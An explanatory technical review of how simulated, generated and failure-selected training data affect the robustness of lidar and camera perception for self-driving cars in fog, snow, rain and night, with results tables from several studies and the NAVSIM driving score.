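Hahner and colleagues tested the method on the data set from *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (2019), which contains camera, lidar, radar and infrared recordings in several kinds of weather. They trained five detectors on 3,469 clear scans, randomly assigning each scan one of six simulated fog densities, from no fog to 50 metres' visibility. The test scans were all real: 786 in dense fog, 946 in light fog and 1,847 in clear weather.

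The table shows average precision for cars of moderate difficulty, a category based on how large a car appears and how much of it is hidden. The researchers who made the data set also designed the older simulation, to reproduce measurements from a 30-metre fog chamber. The last two columns compare training on the new simulation with training on clear-weather data.

| Detector | Dense fog, clear training | Dense fog, older simulation | Dense fog, new simulation | Change in light fog | Change in clear weather |
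|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN | 46.0 | 46.6 | 47.4 | +0.8 | −0.3 |
| PointRCNN | 45.0 | 47.0 | 48.0 | −0.6 | +0.1 |
| SECOND | 43.0 | 43.6 | 44.0 | −0.4 | +0.8 |
| Part-A² | 38.2 | 41.6 | 42.8 | +1.9 | +0.1 |
| PointPillars | 35.2 | 38.2 | 39.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 |

Training with the new simulation improved every detector in dense fog by 1.0 to 4.6 points, always more than the older simulation did. It made little difference in clear weather, and the results in light fog were mixed. Hahner and colleagues also tried filtering out suspicious points at test time without changing the training, which gained at most 0.6 points in dense fog. Pedestrian detection in dense fog improved for three detectors but fell by at least one point for PV-RCNN and Part-A². The dense fog test contained only 28 cyclists, too few for firm conclusions about cyclist detection.

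These gains are small compared with the loss. PV-RCNN scored 77.1 on clear scans and 46.0 in dense fog, and the simulation recovered 1.4 points of that 31-point drop. Part-A² gained the most, recovering 4.6 of about 36 points. The clear and foggy scans show different scenes, so fog may not explain the whole difference, but the simulation probably recovered only a small part of the loss caused by fog.

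No training may be able to recover part of the loss, because the sensor discards information before the network receives it. *Fog-FWL* (2026) found that the usual way of picking echoes out of the returning signal discards most echoes from objects in dense fog. It proposes recording the full signal instead, though its real recordings so far use only artificial fog. Another option is to add a radar, whose signal passes through water droplets. *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* describes a network that weights each sensor by how much information it provides. In hard scenes, this network beat other ways of combining sensors by more than 8 points in clear weather, fog and snow.

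### Snowflakes and wet roads

Unlike fog, which affects every lidar beam, a snowflake affects only the beams that hit it. Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2022), in *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection*, therefore simulate individual flakes at random positions around the sensor, with sizes and numbers that depend on the snowfall rate. They then calculate which flakes each beam hits and what share of the beam each flake blocks.

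An echo's strength is proportional to the share of the beam that hits the object and falls with the square of the distance. Suppose a flake 10 metres away blocks a tenth of the beam, and the rest reaches an equally reflective car 40 metres away. The flake's echo is proportional to 0.1/10² = 0.001 and the car's to 0.9/40² ≈ 0.00056, so the flake's echo is nearly twice as strong and replaces the car's. If the car's echo had been stronger, the simulation would have kept the point and lowered its intensity. The simulation also covers wet roads, which act partly like a mirror and send less light back to the sensor.

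Hahner and colleagues added simulated snow to every tenth training scan and tested seven detectors on real snow from the same data set, averaging three training runs for each. They required a closer match between predicted and labelled boxes than in the main fog results, so the snow and fog scores are not comparable. The table shows how the combined snow and wet-road simulation changed average precision for cars.

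| Detector | Heavy snow, clear training | Change in heavy snow | 0–30 m | 30–50 m | 50–80 m | Change in light snow | Change in clear weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN | 39.7 | +2.1 | +3.3 | +1.0 | +0.8 | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| Voxel R-CNN | 39.5 | +1.3 | +1.4 | +1.5 | +1.0 | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| CenterPoint | 38.7 | +1.5 | +2.0 | +3.0 | +0.2 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| Part-A² | 36.6 | +0.9 | +1.5 | +1.5 | −0.4 | +0.6 | −0.4 |
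| PointRCNN | 36.7 | +0.8 | +2.0 | −0.2 | −0.2 | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| SECOND | 36.1 | +1.0 | +2.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| PointPillars | 30.9 | +0.5 | +1.6 | +0.4 | +0.6 | +0.1 | −0.1 |

All seven detectors improved in heavy snow, and for most of them the gain was largest within 30 metres. A car at motorway speed needs to detect obstacles more than 50 metres away, but at that range the detectors trained on clear-weather data scored only 8 to 11 even in clear weather, so the training had little existing ability to improve.

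Heavy snow lowered scores by only 5 to 7 points compared with clear weather, and training with the simulation recovered 7% to 37% of that loss. Four of the seven detectors did better in heavy snow when trained with simulated snowfall alone than when wet roads were simulated too. PointPillars gained 2.1 points with snowfall alone and 0.5 with both.

In heavy snow, training on simulated fog helped only two of the seven detectors and lowered PV-RCNN's score by 1.5 points. Filtering out suspected snowflakes gave most detectors even lower scores, because the filter also removed lidar points on real objects. In clear weather, the filter lowered PV-RCNN's score by 3.9 points.

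More recent work generates bad-weather scans with neural networks instead of equations. *WeatherGen* (2025) notes that researchers need years to collect and label a thousand real bad-weather scans, but only days to generate as many. Its generated snow resembled real recordings more closely than simulated snow did. *ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026) tested PV-RCNN on real snow from CADC, a Canadian driving data set, and found that training only on clear scans gave very poor results. The clear scans came from other sensors, so snow was not the only difference between the training and test data. The paper supplements real scans with generated ones, which add variety in the positions and distances of objects, while the network still learns from the real scans how the sensor behaves in snow.

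### When heavier snow made detection easier

In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) took five detectors trained on clear scans and tested them on real recordings from Michigan's Upper Peninsula, grouping the test scans by the number of falling flakes. Average precision rose as the snowfall got heavier. They found the same trend on CADC, with detectors that they had first adapted to its sensor. Simulations of snowfall usually rest on the opposite assumption, that more snow makes detection harder.

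Falling snow did harm detection. When Yang and Bos removed the flakes from the Michigan scans, average precision improved by 6.7% on average, but it still rose with snowfall. The better explanation for this rise is that cars in heavier snow returned more points. The correlation between snowfall and points per car was 0.82, and the cars were not significantly closer to the sensor. Clean car paint reflects much of a pulse that hits it at an angle away from the sensor, whereas a layer of snow scatters light in all directions and makes the car slightly larger.

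Hahner and colleagues simulated falling snow and wet roads but not snow lying on cars. Their comparison of training methods is still fair, because they tested every detector on the same real scans. But the difference in performance between clear weather and heavy snow does not isolate the effect of falling snow, because snow lying on the cars may also have changed their lidar returns. A test with only simulated falling snow would miss any such change.

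### Training on the most sensitive scans last

Han, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving*, changed the order of the training scans. They made one corrupted copy of each clean scan, using simulated rain or snow, position noise, background clutter, or a higher or lower density of points. They then ran seven existing detectors on both versions, combined the results, and scored how much the detections differed:

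$$u=\Delta_{\text{score}}+\Delta_{\text{box}}+0.5\,\Delta_{\text{miss}}.$$

$\Delta_{\text{score}}$ is the average change in the detectors' confidence, $\Delta_{\text{box}}$ is one minus the average overlap between matching boxes, and $\Delta_{\text{miss}}$ is the share of detections without a match. If the detectors find four cars in the clean scan and three of them in the corrupted one, with an average confidence change of 0.3 and an average overlap of 0.8, the score is 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625. Training runs through the scans from the lowest score to the highest and repeats the same order on every pass. This order is meant to teach the network stable shapes before it is trained on scans that the corruption has badly damaged.

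When PointRCNN was trained on KITTI with corrupted scans in random order, its average precision for cars was 79.6 on clean scans and 64.9 on corrupted ones. Sensitivity order raised these scores to 82.1 and 67.1. The original detector, trained without corrupted scans, scored 61.0 on the corrupted scans, so adding them to the training data improved that score more than ordering them did.

Han and colleagues also combined the ordering with a smaller network, which ran about 20% faster and used less than half the memory. It scored 64.4 on corrupted scans, slightly below a full-size detector retrained on the same data. Accuracy on clean scans sometimes fell sharply. In pedestrian detection, a reduced SECOND network lost 6.1 points on clean KITTI scans and gained only 0.8 on corrupted ones.

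Han and colleagues did not test any of this on real bad weather. The test scans had the same six kinds of corruption, at the same severity, as the training scans, which is the most favourable case for this kind of training. On ONCE, another driving data set, the smaller PointRCNN gained 15 points for cars within 30 metres and almost nothing beyond 50 metres. They point out that changing the training order cannot restore measurements missing from the scan.

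### What real images add for cameras

For *ACDC*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) collected 4,006 road images in Switzerland, about a quarter each in fog, in rain, in snow and at night. They also photographed each scene in clear daylight, which helped annotators label objects they could barely see in the bad-weather image. ACDC uses the same categories as Cityscapes, so researchers can test networks trained on Cityscapes on it directly.

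The networks did very badly. The mean intersection over union of HRNet, then one of the best segmentation networks, fell from 80.4% on Cityscapes to 35.3% on ACDC. The table compares training on clear, simulated and real bad-weather images. SFSU and CMAda are segmentation methods designed for fog.

| Network | Training images | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefineNet | Clear | 46.4 | 29.0 | 52.6 | 43.3 |
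| DeepLabv3+ | Clear | 45.7 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 |
| HRNet | Clear | 38.4 | 20.6 | 44.8 | 35.1 |
| SFSU | Simulated fog | 45.6 | 29.5 | 51.6 | 41.4 |
| CMAda | Simulated and real fog | 51.2 | 32.0 | 53.4 | 47.6 |
| DeepLabv3+ | Labelled real fog | 68.7 | 40.7 | 63.5 | 59.1 |
| DeepLabv3+ | Labelled real, all four conditions | 69.1 | 60.9 | 74.1 | 69.6 |
| HRNet | Labelled real, all four conditions | 74.7 | 65.3 | 77.7 | 76.3 |

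The network trained on simulated fog did no better in real fog than the best network trained on clear-weather images. Training on 400 labelled images of real fog raised DeepLabv3+'s score by 23 points in fog and by 13 to 17 points in the other conditions. Some of this improvement is probably unrelated to weather, because the ACDC training images came from the same recording campaign and camera as the test images.

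Labelling took an average of 3.3 hours per image, but 100 labelled images were enough to raise DeepLabv2, an older network, from 38.0% to 47.1% across all conditions. The best of eight methods that adapt a network with unlabelled bad-weather images reached 45.7%.

Camera simulations have since become more realistic, without solving this problem. Most use Koschmieder's law, which blends each pixel's colour $J$ with the colour of the fog $A$ according to the distance $d$:

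$$I=J\,e^{-\beta d}+A\,(1-e^{-\beta d}).$$

With visibility of 150 metres, $\beta$ is about 0.02, so an object 50 metres away keeps about 37% of its own colour. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, improved the estimates of distance and fog colour. People judged the resulting images more realistic than those of an earlier method in 93% of comparisons. Mohamed and Huang then trained Faster R-CNN on 270,000 Waymo images with and without simulated fog, and tested it on 1,140 real foggy images from the Seeing Through Fog data set.

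When tested on simulated fog, the detectors trained on simulated fog did better than the one trained on clear images. On real fog, the detector trained on clear images had the highest mean average precision, at 6.5%, compared with 6.3% for the detector trained on one density of simulated fog and 5.9% for the one trained on a mixture of densities. An engineer who had only the simulated test would have chosen the wrong detector. However, all three scores on real fog are so low that differences in cameras and places may matter more than the fog.

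Simulated fog was more useful for training a detector before it saw real fog. When Mohamed and Huang trained a detector only on real foggy images, it reached 25.5%. Training first on foggy versions of KITTI raised this to between 25.9% and 27.9%. The method that people had found less realistic had the highest average, but scores varied too much between runs to separate the methods. The result also depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. After pretraining on the Waymo images, the detector did worse at the standard rate than with training on real fog alone, but a rate ten times higher gave a gain of up to 1.2 points.

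The lidar experiments may have gone better partly because Hahner and colleagues simulated weather on scans from the same sensor and data set as the real test scans, so weather was the main difference between training and testing. A carmaker could do the same by training on its own clear-weather recordings with simulated weather added, and testing on real bad-weather recordings from the same cars.

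### Robustness beyond clean accuracy

A network can score higher in bad weather simply because it is better at recognising objects in general. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, introduced effective robustness to separate the two. They plotted each network's accuracy on a standard test set against its accuracy on a set with a distribution shift, and fitted a curve $\beta$ to networks with no special robustness training. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with fog density.) The effective robustness of a network $f$ is

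$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\text{acc}_1(f)),$$

where $\text{acc}_1$ is its standard accuracy and $\text{acc}_2$ its accuracy under the shift. Suppose ordinary networks with 76% standard accuracy usually get 64% under the shift. A network with 76% and 67% then has an effective robustness of 3 points. A larger network may get 80% and 69%, but if that is normal for networks with 80%, its effective robustness is zero, even though it makes fewer errors in both tests.

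A method can raise $\rho$ while lowering both accuracies, so Taori and colleagues also checked whether each method improved accuracy under the shift compared with the same network without it. A useful method should raise $\rho$ and improve accuracy under the shift.

In tests of 204 ImageNet classifiers, most robustness methods gave little or no effective robustness on unaltered photographs from new sources. On a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, effective robustness had a correlation of only 0.24 with robustness to artificial corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to attacks. Training on larger and more varied data was the main exception, but it helped only slightly and not always. In the best case, it reduced the drop in accuracy on the new test set from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points, while one network trained on 300 million images gained nothing.

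Agnihotri and colleagues found a very strong correlation between networks' scores on artificial corruptions and on ACDC, and concluded that researchers do not need to photograph bad weather. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) drew the same conclusion. However, both studies compared raw scores. A generally better network tends to do well on both kinds of image, which could produce a high correlation even if robustness to corruptions did not carry over to real weather at all. Taori and colleagues removed the effect of general performance, so the studies' findings may well be compatible even though they seem to disagree.

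Effective robustness is also harder to calculate for road scenes, because clean accuracy can be a poor guide to performance in bad weather. HRNet scored about 15 points higher than DeepLabv2 on Cityscapes but nearly 3 points lower on ACDC. The ImageNet results followed a much more regular trend, and the shifts in that study were new photographs, unusual scenes and video frames rather than weather.

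Training data had an effect in the same direction in ACDC as in the ImageNet study, but a far larger one. The comparison is not exact, because the ImageNet networks learned from general collections of web images, while the ACDC networks learned from images taken in the same conditions and with the same camera as the test images. Training HRNet on Cityscapes and ACDC together gave a score of 74.8% on ACDC and slightly raised its score on the clear-weather Cityscapes images, from 80.4% to 81.2%.

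## Adding the cases a detector gets wrong

Labelled photographs of real bad weather are useful but slow to produce, and a carmaker's test fleet records far more images than anyone could label, so engineers have to choose which to label. They can test the current detector and train it on more examples of what it gets wrong. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tried this in 2018 on computer-generated road scenes, and the chipmaker NVIDIA tried it in 2020 on real recordings. Adversarial training also uses a network's failures, but it finds them by altering pixels rather than by looking for difficult scenes.

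### Searching generated scenes for failures

Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, call an image that the detector gets wrong a counterexample. Their program makes road scenes by pasting pictures of cars onto pictures of roads, using 36 car models and 35 backgrounds. Fourteen values describe each scene, including the background, the number and positions of the cars, the brightness and the contrast. The program places the cars itself, so it knows the correct boxes and nobody has to draw them. The method works as follows:

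1. A sampler picks a scene description, and the program renders it as an image.
2. The detector runs on the image, and the program compares its boxes with the correct ones.
3. If the detector did badly, the program keeps the image and adds its description to an error table.
4. The program looks for features that the failures in the table have in common and searches for more scenes with those features.
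5. The engineers retrain the detector on the original images plus the counterexamples, and start again.

An image is a counterexample if the detector's precision or recall on it is below 75%. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that match a real car, and recall is the share of real cars that it finds. If the detector misses one of three cars in an image, its recall is 67%, so the image is a counterexample.

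The error table can speed up the search for counterexamples. In one experiment, the car models that appeared most often in failures were a white Porsche, a yellow Corvette and a light green Fiat. The most frequent backgrounds were a narrow forest bridge, an indoor car park and a city centre. When the program concentrated on features from the table, 10,000 tries produced 329 counterexamples, compared with 103 from random sampling.

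The table is less reliable as an explanation of the detector's failures. Dreossi and colleagues concluded from another set of 500 counterexamples that the detector missed white cars driving away on forest roads, a combination that appeared 13 times. But the table lists only failures, so it doesn't show how often the detector got the same combination right.

Dreossi and colleagues tested the method on squeezeDet, a small detector designed for driving. They trained it on 1,500 generated images, and on 750 similar test images its precision and recall were both about 98%. They compared four samplers. Random sampling gives every description the same chance of being chosen, and a Halton sequence spreads its samples more evenly. Cross-entropy sampling keeps shifting towards descriptions that have caused failures. The last sampler is random but requires a minimum difference between counterexamples.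 Each sampler produced 1,500 counterexamples, half for training and half for testing.

The table gives averages over five runs, on a test set that mixes counterexamples from all four samplers.

| Added to the training images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.1% | 76.3% |
| Cropped, flipped and blurred copies | 69.9% | 81.4% |
| Counterexamples, random | 77.0% | 88.2% |
| Counterexamples, Halton | 79.8% | 88.3% |
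| Counterexamples, cross-entropy | 78.4% | 78.7% |
| Counterexamples, random with minimum difference | 76.7% | 88.2% |
| 250 counterexamples from the error table | 76.6% | 88.1% |

Halton sampling did best overall, beating ordinary data augmentation by 9.9 points in precision and 6.9 in recall. But it took 92 seconds per counterexample, compared with 30 for random sampling. The error table gave nearly the same result as random sampling while using a third as many images.

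It is less clear that the gain came from choosing scenes the detector had failed on. The ordinary augmentation only altered existing images, while every counterexample was a new scene. Even the "random" row contains only scenes that the detector had failed on. A fairer comparison would add 750 new scenes chosen without regard to failure, but Dreossi and colleagues did not report one. The first row also understates the original network's performance, because the test set consists entirely of images that this network got wrong.

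When they repeated the whole cycle, counterexamples became harder to find. The first round took about 6 hours, the second 14 and the third 26, and they stopped the fourth after more than 50 hours without finding enough. They regard this as an informal sign of growing assurance in the detector. However, the generator can only draw one to three cars on 35 backgrounds, so the search provides no evidence about pedestrians or rain.

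Dreossi and colleagues also generated all the test images, so that they would come from the same source as the training images, and left real photographs to later work. *VERIFAI* (2019), a toolkit for testing systems that contain AI, reused both the augmentation loop and the error tables on the same detector.

### Choosing real frames to label

With real recordings, engineers can't tell which frames the detector gets wrong until someone has labelled them. In active learning, the network being trained helps to choose which examples people label next. *Scalable Active Learning for Object Detection* (Haussmann, Fenzi and colleagues, 2020) used disagreement between networks in place of known errors.

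NVIDIA's system trains several detectors separately and runs all of them on each unlabelled frame. For every position in the frame and every category, each detector outputs a probability that an object is centred there. With $K$ detectors and probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_K$, whose average is $\bar p$, the disagreement is

$$H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}H(p_k).$$

$H$ is the entropy, which measures uncertainty. It is 0 bits for a probability of 0 or 1, and 1 bit for a probability of 0.5. Suppose one detector gives a 90% probability of a cyclist and another gives 10%. The average is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit, but each detector's own entropy is only 0.47 bits, so the disagreement is 0.53 bits. If both detectors give 50%, they are unsure but agree, so the disagreement is zero. Each frame's score is the highest disagreement anywhere in it, and people label the frames with the highest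 scores.

Haussmann and colleagues first tried this on a collection of 847,000 images that NVIDIA had already labelled. They trained six detectors on 100,000 of the images and used them to choose 200,000 more. A detector trained on the result scored 75.3 in weighted mean average precision, which averages the usual score over several object sizes. One trained with randomly selected images scored 73.4. The chosen images contained 4.8 million bounding boxes, compared with 3.7 million for random selection, so the same number of images costs more to label.

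The more realistic test concerned pedestrians and bicycles at night, which were rare in the original collection. Eight detectors scored 2 million unlabelled night frames, and the system picked the top 19,000. Human experts picked another 19,000, first using data about the recordings and then by eye. The two sets took about the same time to label. The researchers held back a tenth of each set for testing, about 3,800 images in total, and repeated the experiment with three different splits. The table shows the percentage gain in weighted mean average precision over the detector trained without the new images.

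| Test images | Category | Chosen by experts | Chosen by disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| From both selections | Bicycle | +1.36 | +5.94 |
| | Pedestrian | +0.74 | +3.28 |
| | Car | +0.62 | +1.07 |
| From the experts' selection only | Bicycle | +2.28 | +3.18 |
| | Pedestrian | +1.28 | +1.35 |
| | Car | +0.58 | +0.28 |

Haussmann and colleagues describe this as up to four times the improvement from human selection. (For pedestrians, their text gives the experts a gain of 1.1 instead of 0.74, which would make the ratio three.) The figure is a ratio of two small gains, so it does not mean that the detector missed a quarter as many cyclists. The paper does not give the starting scores at night, so readers cannot work out how many it missed.

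The mixed test set favours automatic selection, because half of its images came from frames that the networks had disagreed about. On the experts' images alone, the advantage was much smaller for bicycles and almost disappeared for pedestrians. A cautious reading is that automatic selection did at least as well as the experts and saved them the work of choosing images. Neither test set is a random sample of night driving, so the gain on an ordinary night is unknown.

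The retrained detectors performed about the same as before on the older test set of 33,000 images, so testing on those images alone would have missed the gain at night.

### Where failures mislead

Consecutive video frames tend to get similar scores. A cyclist in view for five seconds appears in 150 frames at 30 frames per second, and choosing the highest-scoring frames could spend much of the labelling budget on that one person. Haussmann and colleagues compared ways to avoid this when choosing 10,000 images. Random selection scored 69.7, selection by highest disagreement scored 70.4, and the best method scored 71.3. The best method multiplies each frame's disagreement by its distance from the nearest frame already chosen, measured in a network's internal features, and takes the frame with the largest product. The human experts also often picked many frames from the same stretch of video.

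Showing the network the same labelled image several times requires no extra labelling. When the system could choose difficult images again, a detector trained on 402,000 different images scored 73.2, compared with 69.2 for one trained on 700,000 random images. Selecting only new images gave 69.5, but by then the system had used most of the collection and had few images left to choose from.

A worse problem is an object that every network misses or misclassifies. Detectors trained on the same data can make the same mistake, and if all eight make it confidently, their disagreement is near zero and active learning will not select the frame. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), at the car supplier Bosch, give the example of electric scooters in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*. Many data sets contain none, so a detector would generally classify the rider as a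 pedestrian. Abrecht and colleagues also point out that a rare but severe event can matter as much for safety as a frequent, milder one, although standard training gives every example the same weight.

The search by Dreossi and colleagues can expose mistakes that a detector makes with high confidence, because the program has the correct answer to compare against. It covers only the objects in its library, so it would miss mistakes about scooters unless someone had added one. Engineers can record examples of hazards they already know about, such as a stopped school bus, without waiting for a network to flag them.

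Some detections are counted as errors only because the label is wrong. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) rechecked KITTI and Cityscapes by having crowd workers mark every visible object and at least 11 people vote on each object's category. They counted the errors in the original labels and expressed them as a share of the original number of boxes. The strict count includes only objects that are at least 40 pixels high and whose category the annotators largely agreed on.

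| Data set | Missing boxes | Misaligned boxes | Wrong category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, strict count | 3.6% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| KITTI, strict count | 2.4% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| Cityscapes, all objects | 8.4% | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| KITTI, all objects | 57.4% | 18.1% | 2.6% |

The 57.4% for KITTI is high partly because it includes objects in regions that the data set's makers deliberately marked "don't care". The strict figures are a better guide to real mistakes, and they are still large enough to matter.

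If a detector finds a pedestrian whom the annotators overlooked, the test counts the detection as a false alarm. Training on this supposed failure would teach the detector to ignore that pedestrian. Selecting failures can therefore concentrate label errors in the training data, so a person should check the labels first. Penquitt and colleagues found that automatic methods for detecting label errors, which work well on artificial errors, perform poorly on real ones. Label errors are harder to find in night images because annotators have trouble seeing in them too.

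Extra data for one category can also reduce accuracy in another. In the experiment with repeated images, the score for bicycles was 65.3, compared with 56.5 for random selection, while the score for cars was 91.9, compared with 92.3. Most engineers would accept that trade-off, but an average over all categories would not show it, and the trade-off in another experiment might be worse.

### Generated driving video

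The 2018 generator could only paste cars onto backgrounds, but current video models can generate a whole drive, seen from several cameras. *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (Ren, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes NVIDIA's system for doing this. The system starts from the labels of a real recording, such as the lane lines and the boxes around other vehicles, and draws them as a bare layout video. A language model rewrites the description of the scene to change the weather or time of day, and a video model generates footage that fits both the layout and the new description. Another model can extend the front view to six cameras. A filter discards clips with visible faults, about 3% of the total. The original labels still apply to the generated footage, as they do to repainted photographs.

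Ren and colleagues tested the result on real recordings. The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for 3D lane detection. All three detectors learned from the same 2,000 real clips, and the last two also used an equal number of altered or generated clips.

| Training clips | All conditions | Rain | Fog | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.532 | 0.458 | 0.524 | 0.547 |
| Real and conventionally altered | 0.546 | 0.483 | 0.551 | 0.558 |
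| Real and generated | 0.566 | 0.506 | 0.572 | 0.581 |

Generated clips helped in every condition, a better result than simulated fog produced in the camera tests on real fog. Conventional alterations, which simulate weather and darkness by changing pixels and need no video model, gave about half as much gain in rain and fog. NVIDIA reports a 10.4% gain in rain, relative to a score of 0.458. The relative gain in fog shrank from 9.4% with 2,000 real clips to 2.4% with 20,000.

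For vehicle detection with one camera, adding generated clips raised average precision from 0.299 to 0.337. Using 20,000 real clips instead of 2,000, with no generated ones, raised it to 0.459. With six cameras, adding half as many generated clips as real ones raised the score from 0.333 to 0.345, but adding an equal number raised it only to 0.335. With lidar and 1,000 real clips, adding generated scans raised the score for buses from 0.155 to 0.181 but lowered the score for cars from 0.371 to 0.366.

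Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks*, found that the apparent benefit of generated images in many earlier tests came from longer training. Researchers had trained one detector on generated images and then on real ones, and compared it with a detector trained only on real images for half as long. When Zeng and colleagues doubled the training of the detector that used only real images from nuScenes, it reached a mean average precision of 38.4, while detectors that also used images from earlier generators scored between 35.4 and 38.1.

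One method inserts three-dimensional models of vehicles and other objects into real video and uses a video model to blend them in. Adding 420 such samples to 28,130 real ones raised the detector's score from 34.5 to 36.1 with the standard training length. When the detectors with and without the added samples were both trained for twice as long, the gain was only from 38.4 to 38.7. At a higher image resolution, the gain was still 1.4 points after training for three times as long. Inserting distant objects helped more than inserting close ones, which tended to hide other road users.

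In their main tests, neither system uses the detector's failures to decide what to generate. *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failure* (2026) argues that this is wasteful, because a network that already handles 95% of its inputs learns nothing from most randomly generated images. Its experiments used simple shapes and artificial scenes, but *DriveDreamer-RSI* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on driving data.

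The method uses the 2018 loop with a modern generator. In each round, the program finds the 75 nuScenes validation scenes on which the detector does worst and records the weakest categories in each. It then searches for training scenes with a similar layout and vehicle movement. An AI agent edits the first frame of each of these training scenes, for example by adding a motorcycle or rain, and a video model generates the rest of the clip. The detector trains on the real and generated clips, and the next round starts from the scenes on which it now does worst.

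With real data alone, the detector's mean average precision was 39.8. Regenerating nearly the whole training set without regard to failures raised it to 41.9 but made the detector worse at finding bicycles. One round of generation targeted at failures reached 44.2 with less than a fifth as many generated frames as the untargeted approach, and three rounds reached 46.0 with about half as many. Longer training can't explain the advantage of targeting, because the detector in the untargeted approach trained on more frames. These results are stronger evidence for using failures than the 2018 study, since they compare targeted with untargeted generation and come from tests on real images.

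The measured gain is probably too high, though, because the same 150 validation scenes were used to find the weaknesses and to measure the improvement. No validation image entered the training data, but the program used those scenes to select what to generate.

Generated data can also contain label errors. When the agent planned all its edits in advance, 117 of 1,248 attempts to insert an object changed nothing in the target area, yet the program accepted them. In one case, this left the training data with a box around a pedestrian who did not exist. Letting the agent see the result of each edit and try again reduced this problem. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies a similar loop to models that plan the drive. It tests the model in specially built scenarios after each round of training and uses the failures to guide the next set.

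Generated images may also help when a carmaker enters a new area. *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) reports that a camera detector called DETR3D scored 48.8 when trained on real images from the target area and 40.0 when trained on real images from elsewhere. Adding generated images to the ones from elsewhere raised the score to 51.0. A second detector, PETR, showed the same pattern, with scores of 55.2, 50.6 and 55.8. Generated images could not fully replace real ones, since PETR did slightly worse on them alone than on real images from elsewhere. The method relies on a virtual copy of the target area. With generated images made without this copy, DETR3D scored only 29.4.

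Waymo, which runs the most prominent robotaxi service, has published much less. It has announced a world model, a network that generates driving scenes and continues them in response to the car's actions (Waymo, 2026). The model builds on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 and produces matching camera and lidar data. Engineers can change the weather, the road layout or the behaviour of other road users, and the published examples include a tornado, a flooded street and an elephant. Waymo presents the model as a simulator that prepares its driving system for rare events and tests it on them.

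The announcement includes no measurements showing whether the generated scenes reduced perception errors on real roads. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* also noted the lack of benchmark results and independent evaluations. Mohamed and Huang's fog experiments showed that realistic footage is not enough to settle the question.

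## Corrupted images in the training of 2026 driving models

Some recent benchmarks score the path a car plans, because detecting more cyclists does not guarantee a safer path around them. *GWMDriveVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) scored the paths that ten families of driving models planned from clean and artificially corrupted camera images. Training on blurred and darkened images roughly halved the number of points that the paper's smaller model lost to corruption. A larger model with adapted visual features halved this drop again.

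### From camera image to planned path

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and language as input and outputs an action, in this case a path for the car. DriveBase, the smaller model, has two parts. A vision-language model with about 2 billion weights, pretrained on images and text, turns one front-camera image into features. A planner with 34 million weights combines these features with the car's speed and acceleration and a command such as "turn left". The planner starts with a random path and refines it in a few steps into a plan for the next four seconds.

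The planner first learns to imitate the paths that human drivers took. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, it proposes eight paths for a scene, the training program scores them, and paths with above-average scores become more likely.

### The driving score

The main score is PDMS, which comes from *NAVSIM* (2024), a benchmark built from recorded drives. For each scene,

$$\text{PDMS}=100\cdot NC\cdot DAC\cdot\frac{5\,EP+5\,TTC+2\,C}{12}.$$

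All five terms lie between 0 and 1:

- $NC$ is 0 if the car causes a collision with a road user and 0.5 if it hits a static object.
- $DAC$ is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area.
- $EP$ compares the car's progress with what a rule-based planner could safely achieve.
- $TTC$ is 0 if the car would soon hit something by holding its speed and direction.
- $C$ measures comfort.

A safe, comfortable plan that makes 90% of the achievable progress scores 95.8. If it passes too close to another vehicle, so that $TTC$ is 0, it scores 54.2, and if it hits a pedestrian, it scores 0.

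The test set leaves out scenes that a car could handle by holding its speed and direction. On the remaining scenes, that strategy scores 20.6, a network without a camera scores 65.6, and human drivers score 94.8.

The model receives input from the scene once and cannot revise its plan during the four seconds. The other road users move as they did in the recording, so if the car cuts in front of a cyclist, the cyclist does not brake or swerve in response. Small errors also can't build up as they would on a real drive, where each one changes the model's next input. *NAVSIM* lists further gaps, including that PDMS does not account for traffic lights and stop signs and gives little weight to traffic behind the car.

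### Blur and darkness in training

Fu and colleagues trained DriveBase's planner on equal shares of clean, blurred and half-brightness images, and kept the vision-language model's weights frozen. After the imitation stage, blur and darkness lowered the planner's score by 0.38 points on average, compared with 2.20 for a planner trained only on clean images. The two planners scored about the same on clean images.

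Reinforcement learning on only clean images undid part of this gain. It raised DriveBase's clean score from 86.8 to 91.1, but also increased the drop under blur and darkness from 0.38 to 0.84. Under blur, the planner kept more of its progress but lost safety margin.

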